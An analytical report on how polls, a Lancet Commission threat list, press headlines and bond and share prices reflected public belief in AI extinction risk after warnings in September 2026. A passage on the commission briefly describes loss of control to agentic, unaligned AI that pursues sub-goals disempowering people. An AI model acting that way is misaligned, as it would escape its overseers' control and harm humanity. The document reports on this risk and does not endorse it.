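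These results are consistent if many people who would accept a pause prefer a slowdown when a poll offers that option. A campaigner could cite the plurality for a pause, and an AI company could cite polls from the same month showing that most people do not want to stop, but both would be leaving out the large group who prefer a slowdown. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and that eight in ten wanted it kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Like the other polls, it suggests that people want slower development, but it does not show how far they would go.

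### A survey from the spring

On October 20, Chapman University in California published its yearly survey of what Americans fear. Two fears about AI had entered the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process ranked third, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. The survey came out six weeks after Coxon's resignation, and the change looked like an effect of the headlines on a ranking, something none of the September polls had measured.

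Chapman University's 2026 survey results came out after the September headlines, but they cannot show the headlines' effect. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that Chapman collected the data in the spring. According to Chapman's *What are Americans really afraid of?*, the researchers usually do the fieldwork in spring and put out press releases the following autumn. The 2026 results are therefore a baseline from before the headlines.

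The first appearance in the top ten may not reflect a rise in fear either. The alphabetical list in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) has one entry under artificial intelligence, AI replacing people in the workforce. 49.2% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of it. The questions about AI in politics and the economy appear to be new in 2026, and if so, those fears could not have made the top ten in 2025.

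Marketplace's summary was that Americans fear AI more than climate change. That is true of the two AI items in the top ten, but its correspondent also reported that AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships ranked just behind climate change. Neither of the two in the top ten is about extinction, though the programme's host responded to the correspondent's list of them with a quip about "AI destroying the world".

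Chapman found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, by contrast, frequent users were much more likely than non-users to be concerned about AI ending humanity. The questions were different, but the population of frequent users had also changed. In 2023 they were mostly early adopters, and by 2026 they included a large part of the workforce.

### Belief without priority

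Only 6% of voters named AI when The Argument asked about top issues, and no autumn poll appears to have repeated the question. It is therefore unknown whether the gap between voters' belief in the risk and the priority they give it narrowed in September.

SmarterArticles argues that it did not. The blog lists what one would expect from a country where most people think AI will probably destroy humanity, such as huge petitions, boycotts and a bloc of single-issue voters, and concludes that nothing happened. It may well be right, but its evidence predates September. About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the protest it describes, which took place on February 28. The survey it cites on what Americans worry about most is Gallup's from March, in which healthcare came first. AI was not among the 16 categories Gallup offered, so its absence from the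 results doesn't show that respondents weren't worried about it.

The blog appeared on October 12, less than five weeks after the resignation. It draws comparisons with causes such as same-sex marriage and bans on smoking in public places, whose movements took decades to build. The lack of mass protest after a month is therefore weak evidence that the belief doesn't move people to act.

In a conversation about the poll, Jain compared AI with abortion to explain when the gap might close. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular beforehand, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the court had done it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way. There is a hint of this in the poll, where voters opposed bans on automation in most industries but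 not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

On this account, September should have changed little. Coxon and Hubinger gave people a strong reason to think the danger was real, but nobody lost a job or a relative because of what they wrote, so for most voters the danger remained as theoretical as it had been in August.

Quinnipiac did find people willing to give something up for AI safety, with 86% saying companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But slower development is a small sacrifice for people who already think it is going too fast. A question that made respondents choose between AI safety and lower prices would better measure how much they prioritize safety.

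### Inflated fear or late news

Commentators disagreed over whether the public was overreacting. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, granted that anxiety about AI is rational but called ten days of conversation about it "absurd and irresponsible". Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thought the press was obsessed with doomsday and missing a deadlier problem, which was that American regulators no longer function. He also pointed out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, regarded extinction as a story the AI industry had imposed on everyone else.

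Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same two weeks. He thought the recent reports about AI's destructive power justified both fear and aggressive regulation. On this view, people became more worried because they had learned something true.

The case for inflation is that the news contained very little new information. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and a 10% estimate is ordinary among people who publish such numbers.

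Most readers had probably not known this, however, and some of it was new to everyone. When the head of alignment research at a leading company writes that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, he is describing the state of his own work, which he is well placed to know. That is better evidence than his 10% estimate, since nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. Bode's point about the four months is fair but incomplete, because Coxon had done the same kind of work at OpenAI before that.

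The public still had only a partial picture of what insiders thought. Coxon, Hubinger and Chughtai chose to speak, but thousands of their colleagues did not. Samuel Marks, who works on oversight at Anthropic, also spoke and, according to Hopkins, backed Coxon. Hubinger wrote "we", but he was giving his own account of what other people think, and no one has polled the staff. The headlines therefore did not establish that most AI researchers expect a catastrophe.

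The Politico poll poses a problem for Ball's argument that the fear comes from the industry. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least about 13% of respondents (63 − 50) saw one without saying that the leaders were sincere. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people evidently worry about AI without trusting the industry, though they may still have got the idea from its warnings.

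Both readings also explain why belief rose, but the polls have not established that it did. If Yahoo's figure is sound, more than half of Americans already thought in October 2025 that AI would probably destroy humanity. The week clearly brought a surge of attention, but it is uncertain whether it made many people think extinction more likely, because no pollster has published answers to an identical question about extinction asked shortly before and shortly after.

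One way to test the two readings is to see whether the worry lasts. Fear that came from repetition alone should fade when the coverage does, while people who learned something should mostly go on believing it. No November poll appears to have repeated any of the September questions about extinction. On November 5, YouGov asked Americans *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), but someone could expect bad effects on society without expecting anyone to die. Every summer since 2023, Pew Research Center has asked whether people are more concerned or excited about AI, and Chapman does its fieldwork each spring, so in 2027 both should have comparable figures from after the headlines.

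## The Lancet Commission's list of threats and how the press reported it

On October 11, 2026, a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a commission of health experts presented a list of 17 threats to human health at the World Health Summit in Berlin. The medical journal *The Lancet* had set up the commission and published its report. The experts singled out nuclear war and malicious AI as threats that could cause human extinction by 2100, though they considered this unlikely. Two days later, a financial website said that AI led the list.

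### How the commission chose the threats

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health began work after it was announced in December 2022. Natalia Kanem, then head of the UN Population Fund, chaired it with Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. It had 35 members, according to *The Lancet* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant. IHME (2022) had said the members would include leaders of public health institutions, "global thought leaders" and youth representatives, so most of them presumably know more about disease than about AI.

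The commission's original plan did not include AI. IHME named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and drug resistance, and left room for other threats that might emerge. Down To Earth's *Lancet's new commission aims to tackle potential public health threats* also listed food insecurity and the erosion of women's reproductive rights. ChatGPT had been out for two weeks at the time. The commission added AI within the next few years, perhaps because the technology had improved or because it was being widely discussed.

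The commissioners defined a threat as one of the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. They looked at hundreds of candidates and kept 17. For each one, they modelled plausible best and worst scenarios for 2025 to 2100 and measured the gap between them in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death, and Covid caused about 500 million DALYs.

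The commission arranged the results as a pyramid, with nuclear war and malicious AI at the top. The next level has 15 threats that each account for more than a billion avoidable DALYs. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists them: air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, the collapse of health aid, conventional war, alcohol, high blood pressure, income inequality, low education, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. A wider range of diseases and risks forms the base.

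Asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes could also kill everyone, but the commission left them out as too improbable before 2100. It left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. Nobody has built an AI capable of killing everyone either, but forecasters had put numbers on that risk.

### Whether AI leads the list

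The pyramid places AI and nuclear war together on its top level, so it does not rank AI above nuclear war. The DALY estimates can be used to rank threats, and Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) printed them for six of the threats.

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low education | 16.1 billion |
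| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

By this measure, AI ranks fourth at best. It is 11% ahead of nuclear war, so a writer could defend "AI leads" for the two threats that might end humanity, but not for all 17.

The figures for AI and nuclear war reflect probability as well as harm. For example, the commission estimated that preventing nuclear conflict could avert about 133 million deaths. That is an average over many possible futures, most of them without a nuclear war. A 10% chance of a war that kills 1.33 billion people would give the same figure, as would a 2% chance of one that kills 6.65 billion.

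For the probabilities, the commission relied on other people's forecasts. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traced them to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4% and AI experts put it at 3%. The choice between those two numbers matters a great deal. Suppose that extinction in mid-century would cost nine billion people 50 years of healthy life each, or 450 billion DALYs. The expected loss is then

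0.004 × 450 = 1.8 billion

on the superforecasters' estimate, and

0.03 × 450 = 13.5 billion

on the experts'. The first would put AI just below climate change, and the second just below income inequality. (Both leave out disasters that kill only part of humanity, so they are too low as estimates of the whole risk.)

The comparison with climate change is also shaky because the commission counted only the direct harms of warming that it could measure, such as extreme heat and air pollution, and left out displacement, drought and effects on mental health. It also counted only the difference in harm between about 1.8°C and 4.4°C of warming. The AI figure depends on disasters that have never happened. AI's score is 5.5 times that of climate change, but much of that gap could come from what the commission chose to count.

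### What "malicious AI" covers

The commission's best-known example is someone using AI to design a biological weapon. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that the commission also described attacks that bring down governments or financial systems, and AI-generated falsehoods that spread through medicine, politics and food supply. The last item on the commission's list of pathways is "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", which might pursue sub-goals that lead to people being disempowered or eliminated.

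The commission did consider loss of control, but put it under "malicious use", which suggests something else. A system can escape control without a malicious user or any malice of its own. Readers who see only that phrase will probably picture a terrorist using a chatbot and conclude that keeping AI away from terrorists would solve the problem, but that would not stop a company from losing control of its own model.

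Cribb's account may contain errors. It puts the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, while Anderson reports 3%. It also attributes to the commission a passage that matches, nearly word for word, the abstract of ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species*. The commission may have quoted the abstract, or Cribb may have confused the two documents. The passage on loss of control is probably genuine, because it is detailed and fits the rest of the section on AI.

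The heading also covers engineered pandemics, which other rankings list separately. The 15 lesser threats include natural pandemics but not engineered ones, which seem to appear only as something AI might help to make. Toby Ord gave engineered pandemics their own entry and ranked them second, after AI. Merging the two threats makes AI look more dangerous and removes one of the main risks to compare it with.

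### What the headlines kept and dropped

An editorial that *The Lancet* published with the report says most plainly that "the likelihood of both dangers remains low", although either would be an apocalypse. Kanem spoke of a "non-zero risk" at the launch. Most of the coverage left "low" out of both the headline and the subheading.

Four outlets named AI and nuclear war together: bdnews24 in *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026), Euronews in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026), Common Dreams in *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), and the men's lifestyle site BroBible in Charles's *Scientists Identify 17 Global Threats* (2026). Two others named only AI: Kommersant, whose full headline translates as "The Lancet: AI could destroy humanity by 2100", and the financial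 site 24/7 Wall St., in McIntyre's *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100* (2026).

The table covers only headlines and subheadings. (bdnews24 restored the word "low" in its first sentence.)

| Headline | AI limited to misuse | Nuclear war | "Low" | Other 15 threats | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bdnews24 | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Some kept, in subheading | Nothing |
| Common Dreams | Kept | Kept | Kept, in subheading | Dropped | Nothing |
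| Charles | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Picture of a robot hand on a nuclear button |
| Euronews, website | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Kept, in subheading | Nothing |
| Euronews, social media | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, in subheading | Nothing |
| Kommersant | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Nothing |
| McIntyre | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, as threats to human survival | AI "leads" |

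Euronews gave one article two titles. The title on its website mentioned nuclear war and malicious AI, in that order, while the title shown on social media was "Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says". The second title contains nothing false, but someone who read only that title would reasonably conclude that the study was about AI.

The text of McIntyre's article contradicts its headline by putting climate change, armed conflict and pandemics at the top of the list. That ranking is also wrong, because the commission put none of the three in the top level of its pyramid, and obesity had the largest DALY figure. The line under the headline describes all 17 threats as able to end humanity, which is implausible for smoking. McIntyre also wrote that an AI which spread a deadly enough pathogen would have "accomplished its goal of erasing humanity", leaving out the commission's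 malicious human and attributing the motive to the AI.

Kommersant restored nuclear war and the limit to malicious use in its first sentence, but never mentioned that the risk was low. It misreported the commission's threshold, a billion lost years of healthy life, as a billion people who could die or lose their health. Twenty million people losing 50 healthy years each would reach that threshold. The article said there were 15 further threats but listed only 14, omitting conventional armed conflict. It also attributed the word "apocalypse" to the experts, but bdnews24 made clear that it came from the journal's editorial.

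Seven other outlets named neither AI nor nuclear war in their headlines. Some were careful, such as IFLScience's *Global Experts Identify 17 “Catastrophic” Threats To Human Health This Century* (2026), which mentioned two threats with "extinction potential" and left readers to find out which. Others were careless, such as the Russian site InoSMI, which translated an article from the German newspaper *Die Welt* under the headline *Человечество исчезнет к 2100-му году. Нас поджидают 17 фатальных угроз* (2026), or "Humanity will disappear by 2100. 17 fatal threats await us". This headline changed "could" to "will" within days, as happened with the 42% of chief executives.

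By contrast, the Indian outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) stated in its Malayalam headline that the next global health disaster will not come from a pandemic. Its summary says only that the disaster need not come from one, and the commission's list includes natural pandemics. The summary names air pollution, climate change, obesity and drug resistance, but not AI.

Two of these 13 outlets put AI alone in the main headline and none put nuclear war alone there, though the 13 are not a representative sample of the world's press. The commission had given editors no reason to prefer either threat. AI had been in the news for a month and was the newer of the two stories.

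### What a commission's opinion is worth

A survey asks each person the same question separately and counts the answers, whereas a commission's organisers choose members who debate and then sign one text. Unlike a poll, that text gives readers definitions, reasons, and a common unit for measuring obesity and nuclear war. But it does not show how many of the 35 members think AI could end humanity. A specialist in air pollution, for example, may have signed because of what the report says about air pollution. Counting the report as 35 votes would therefore be a mistake, and it doesn't help estimate the share of experts who think AI could end humanity.

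The report also provides no new estimate of probability, because its 3% figure comes from the tournament. Anyone who cites both the tournament and *The Lancet* as evidence that extinction from AI is possible is citing the same forecasters twice. Cribb overlooked the figure's origin when calling the report the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of human extinction this century.

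Anderson pointed out that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is over three times the 3% figure and covers a much shorter period. But Hubinger's estimate is a single insider's view from September 2026, while the 3% is a median from four years earlier, before AI outpaced the tournament's short-range forecasts.

The report is better evidence about priority. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* describes existential risks as largely outside mainstream public health. A group led by two prominent public health figures has now put two such risks at the top of its pyramid. Few of its members are likely to have had an AI product to advertise, so it is hard to accuse them of marketing. They were still relying on specialists for technical judgment, however.

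No detailed critique of the commission's method appears to have followed the launch, though Anderson's report was sceptical in tone and called the warning "sombre if uncertain". At the event, Kanem addressed the likely objection that a list with both obesity and nuclear war on it is too broad to be useful. She said the definition was "deliberately inclusive" because it covers the largest health losses that policy can still change.

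A stronger objection is that the top two threats have the weakest data. The commission could cite 22 accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010 for nuclear war, but only forecasts for extinction from AI. It seems to have accepted the point, since Cribb quotes it as calling its conclusion about the two threats "tenuous". CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of an interview with Murray, describes malicious AI as a "wildcard" that has to be taken into account.

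The commission also wants a permanent monitor to track the threats and update the estimates, with a review every year. If the monitor keeps the same definitions and asks forecasters again, it could show whether AI's rank changes after a month like September 2026. AI's probability will stay the same if the monitor keeps using the forecasts from 2022.

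## What share and bond prices say about AI risk

Investors who act on the belief that AI might end humanity risk money, unlike people who only tell a pollster they believe it. Prices also reflect the decisions of people who would never answer a survey. Two claims about AI risk rest on prices: that calm markets show investors do not expect a disaster, and that the boom in AI shares makes the technology, and so its dangers, look larger than they are.

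### Why expected extinction should raise interest rates

The best argument for learning about extinction from markets concerns bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the fact that people save in order to spend later. If they expect to be dead, they have less reason to save, and borrowers must offer more interest to attract their money. The same happens if people expect AI to make them much richer, because they will hardly need the savings. A common way to write the argument is

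r = ρ + δ + γg,

where

- *r* is the real interest rate, meaning the yearly rate after inflation;
- *ρ* is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future merely because it comes later;
- *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction;
- *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person;
- *γ* measures how fast extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.

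Chow and colleagues include the extinction risk in *ρ*, but giving it a separate term, *δ*, makes its effect easier to see. Suppose someone lends $100 for a year, with a 1% chance that nobody will be alive to repay her or to spend the money. Leaving impatience and growth aside, she needs $100 / 0.99 = $101.01 back to break even on average. A 1% yearly chance of extinction therefore adds about one percentage point to the interest rate.

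With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and growth at 1%, the real rate is 2%, and the extinction risk raises it to 3%. If AI instead raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

In January 2023, when Chow and colleagues first published the argument in an essay, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that period or markets were badly wrong. Others used low rates as evidence that such AI was far off. For example, an appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) treats interest rates and asset prices as investors' forecast that it is not close.

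### What current rates can and cannot rule out

Real rates are no longer low. The usual measure is the yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, according to *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (EconoTimes, 2026), and *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) gave a slightly higher figure four days later. The 30-year real yield reached 3.02% on August 20. *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) reported that investors had not seen a 3% real yield on long bonds for 25 years.

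These yields almost exactly match the 3% in the example with a 1% yearly chance of extinction. But the formula also gives 3% with no extinction risk if growth is 2% instead of 1%, or if *γ* is 2 instead of 1. Nobody can measure *ρ*, *γ* or expected growth precisely enough to work out *δ* from the rate.

Changes in the rate can mislead in the same way. The yield on ordinary 30-year Treasury bonds rose from a low of 4.632% on February 27 to a peak of 5.664% on October 5, four weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). A new 1% yearly chance of extinction would add about as much as this 1.03-point rise. But the United States and Israel struck Iran the day after the low, and oil prices and expected central bank rates rose in the following months. Inflation doesn't fully explain the rise, since most of the increase in ten-year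 yields between February and late September was in real yields, according to *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026). The AI boom may have contributed by adding to demand in an economy already at full employment, which can push up interest rates even if nobody expects extinction or extraordinary growth.

The formula is more useful for working out which beliefs bond prices could reveal. The table shows how much each of several forecasts would raise the real interest rate if every investor shared it and the danger stayed constant over time.

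| Forecast of extinction from AI | Points added to the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005 |
| AI experts in the same tournament: 3% by 2100 | 0.04 |
| Geoffrey Hinton: 10–20% within 30 years | 0.35–0.75 |
| Evan Hubinger: more than 10% within 10 years | More than 1 |
| Alex Turner: one in three within 10 years | About 4 |

In November the 30-year yield fell by 0.185 points in six trading days, more than four times what the AI experts' forecast would add to it. Bond prices would therefore look much the same if every investor accepted the tournament's estimates, so calm markets are no evidence against those estimates. But if most investors shared Turner's view, extinction risk alone would add four points to the yield. The real yield is 3%, so impatience and growth together would have to contribute minus one point, which is decent evidence that most investors don't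 share his view.

### Bond yields around the release of new models

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields changed when news about AI arrived. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and tracks yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it.

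Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

To check whether this result could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real set. They also corrected for testing many bonds at once. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, a result as extreme as theirs would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With a 30-day window, it would occur 13% of the time, so the evidence that yields fell is stronger than the evidence that they stayed down.

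They then split the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved closer. The interest-rate argument predicts that yields should instead rise if faster progress makes investors expect either extinction or a huge boom.

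With *γ* at 2, the formula implies that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. Investors would have had to believe in late 2022 that the yearly chance was nearly 3% or more, and then give up most of that belief while AI improved rapidly. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves consider the estimates surprisingly large.

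They also found more direct evidence that changing fears of extinction cannot be the whole explanation. Ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS would both be worthless if everyone died, so a change in the chance of extinction should move their prices in the same proportion. But around the releases, long-dated ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS.

Economists have proposed several other reasons for the fall:

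- AI may shift wealth towards shareholders. People who mainly hold safe bonds may then expect to be poorer, and save more. Caleb Maresca built a model of this in 2026. His earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) had found that competition for wealth before AI arrives could push rates *up* to 10–16%.
- The gains may go to rich households, which save a large part of what they receive and so increase the supply of savings.
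- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. The price of insurance against a US default gives this little support, since it hardly moved around the releases.

The type of model may also matter. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

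Commentators have simplified these results. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No", but it discussed the paper's first version, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy, because bonds with no direct connection to AI respond to it. MIT Sloan, the business school of Andrews' university, reported that bond prices had fallen, but it was yields that fell, which means that prices rose.

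### Can investors bet on the end of the world?

An obvious objection to this approach is that traders cannot collect on a bet on extinction, because they and whoever owes them the money would be dead.

Defenders of the interest-rate argument reply that it doesn't depend on anyone being paid after a catastrophe. People who expect one can borrow now, or stop saving, and enjoy the money while they are alive. A trader can also profit without any disaster by betting that bond prices will fall as other investors become afraid. But few people can borrow large sums to spend without collateral, and the trader's bet pays only if that fear spreads well before the catastrophe. Prices might therefore never reflect a danger that most people noticed too late.

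Some people who worry about extinction may even save more. Their savings would be worthless if humanity died out, so they might plan only for the futures in which it survives, and want to be well prepared for those. Chow and colleagues cite research linking people's expectations of death to how much they save, but people who expect only their own death can still leave money to their children, which would be impossible if everyone died.

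The effect on bond yields also depends on the kind of disaster investors fear. If AI killed a tenth of humanity and wrecked the economy, the survivors would badly need safe assets. Fear of such an event makes government bonds more attractive and lowers their yields, as Andrews and Farboodi note. An investor who fears both extinction and a lesser catastrophe could have reasons to sell bonds and to buy them, and the effects on yields could cancel out.

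Another objection is that traders look only a few years ahead. A fund manager who bets against 30-year bonds in 2026 because of a danger in 2045 may lose clients long before then. Pension funds and insurers plan over decades, but they hold long-term bonds largely because they have to match the pensions and claims they have promised to pay, whatever they think of AI.

Finally, few investors may hold this view. As a rough example, if people who see a 1% yearly chance of extinction control a tenth of all savings, and everyone else sees no chance, interest rates rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. Chow and colleagues reply that ordinary savers can be completely short-sighted as long as market prices reflect the danger. But that requires some traders who both believe in the danger and have enough money to move prices in the market for US government debt, one of the largest in the world.

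Companies with strong beliefs about AI seem to act on them through their investment spending. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that large technology firms' spending makes sense only if they expect very high growth. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates.

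Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the part of the argument about growth, pointing out that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new goods that people want badly, extra money may remain valuable to them however rich they get, so they will keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept this, but note that expected extinction would still raise rates.

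Unlike quotations, bond prices reflect the decisions of investors who have never said anything about AI. But investors with more money affect prices more, and those who have considered extinction and rejected it affect prices in the same way as those who have never thought about it. Calm markets therefore suggest that the owners of most of the world's savings are not acting on a belief in a high risk of extinction soon, but these owners may not have considered the risk at all.

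### AI shares during the warnings of September 2026

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues explain that share prices could rise if investors expect a safe and powerful AI to increase company profits, but fall if they expect an unsafe one to destroy those profits. Even the effect of safe AI is unclear, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

The September warnings illustrate the problem. Hof (2026) had already appeared on Friday, September 11, under the headline *AI's existential crisis explodes but AI companies plunge ahead anyway*. The fall in shares that made the news came on Monday, September 14, two days after Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown.

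Investors sold only some AI-related shares. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an index of chipmakers was down almost 6% that morning, while Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. Investors pricing in extinction would have had little reason to prefer Microsoft to Nvidia. Gil Luria, an analyst, gave *Fortune* a more ordinary explanation. If progress slows, the companies that buy chips can stop building data centres and keep the profits from those they already have, while the companies that sell chips lose orders.

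*AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) reports that Nvidia closed down 3.3% and AMD 4%, while a fund that tracks the Nasdaq lost only 0.5%. Some of the fund's loss may have been unrelated to AI, because Brent crude had risen above $108 a barrel, the ten-year Treasury yield had touched 5%, and traders increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. Investors were mostly trading on the chance of a slowdown in AI development, so "doomsday trade" is a poor description of the sell-off.

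Professional investors bought more technology shares after a month of extinction warnings, and sold when they began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off. Each month, Bank of America asks fund managers whether they hold more or less of each type of share than their benchmark. The percentage of managers holding more technology exceeded the percentage holding less by 30 points in September and by 37 points in the survey of October 2–8, the widest margin since August 2020, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026). The margin fell to 12 points in November, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). By then, 52% of managers expected at least one of the big data centre owners to cut its spending within six months.

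In September, a third of managers in the same survey named a disorderly rise in bond yields as the biggest danger to markets, according to Investment Week's *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk* (2026). By November, 34% named an AI bubble, up from 23% a month earlier, making it the top risk, while the share naming bond yields had fallen to 13%, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). A manager who fears a bubble is worried that AI will earn too little, which is almost the opposite of worrying that it will become too powerful to control. A headline saying that investors now rank AI as the world's top risk would therefore be misleading.

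### Does the boom make the danger look larger?

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US output. Since ChatGPT launched, seven companies have accounted for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies. Their value more than tripled, while the value of the rest rose by about half.

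AI's effect on the economy so far is much smaller than someone would guess from share prices alone. Furman estimated that the construction boom had raised US output by about 0.3%. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American production. Including extra spending by people whose shares have gained value, the total was about 0.6%. He used a single Federal Reserve model and left out any gains in productivity, which he considered small and debatable.

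They would overestimate the danger only if rising share prices increased coverage of extinction or made people think it more likely. There is very little direct evidence for either effect, and no published study appears to have tested them.

The September fall in chip shares is only anecdotal evidence that share prices affect news coverage of AI risk. The fall gave financial reporters a reason to write about existential risk, and Roytburg's article opened with it. Readers who follow markets but not AI may have first read about the subject there. But coverage was already heavy before the shares fell, and the executives' call for a slowdown prompted both the fall and many of the articles about it. The episode is much clearer evidence that news affects share prices than the reverse.

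The longer trends don't settle the question either. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, awareness of the risk rose while AI shares boomed, but AI systems also became far more capable in those years, and hundreds of millions of people began to use them. Either change could have raised awareness even if share prices had no effect.

A better test would count the articles about extinction in the week after AI shares moved for unrelated reasons, such as a jump in the oil price. Pollsters could similarly ask the same question about extinction before and after a crash.

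People can also learn about the risk from investment news. Data centres provide the computing power that companies use to develop stronger models, so a reader who learns that spending on them has doubled has some reason to expect dangerous systems sooner. A rise in share prices is much weaker evidence. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 around the 30 model releases, so share prices do not closely follow news about what AI can do.

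The same reasoning applies if the boom ends. Shares could crash because competition drives down the price of AI services, even while the models keep improving. Investors would then have been wrong about profits, but concluding from the crash that the danger had also been hype would repeat the mistake of inferring danger from the boom.

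## Experiments on whether extinction headlines crowd out other concerns

Since 2023, critics have argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both of the Oxford Internet Institute, made this argument on May 15, two weeks before the extinction statement. They warned against science fiction "dressed up as science" and asked readers to focus on today's problems.

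In June the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine pushes countries to race for the technology, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also said it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

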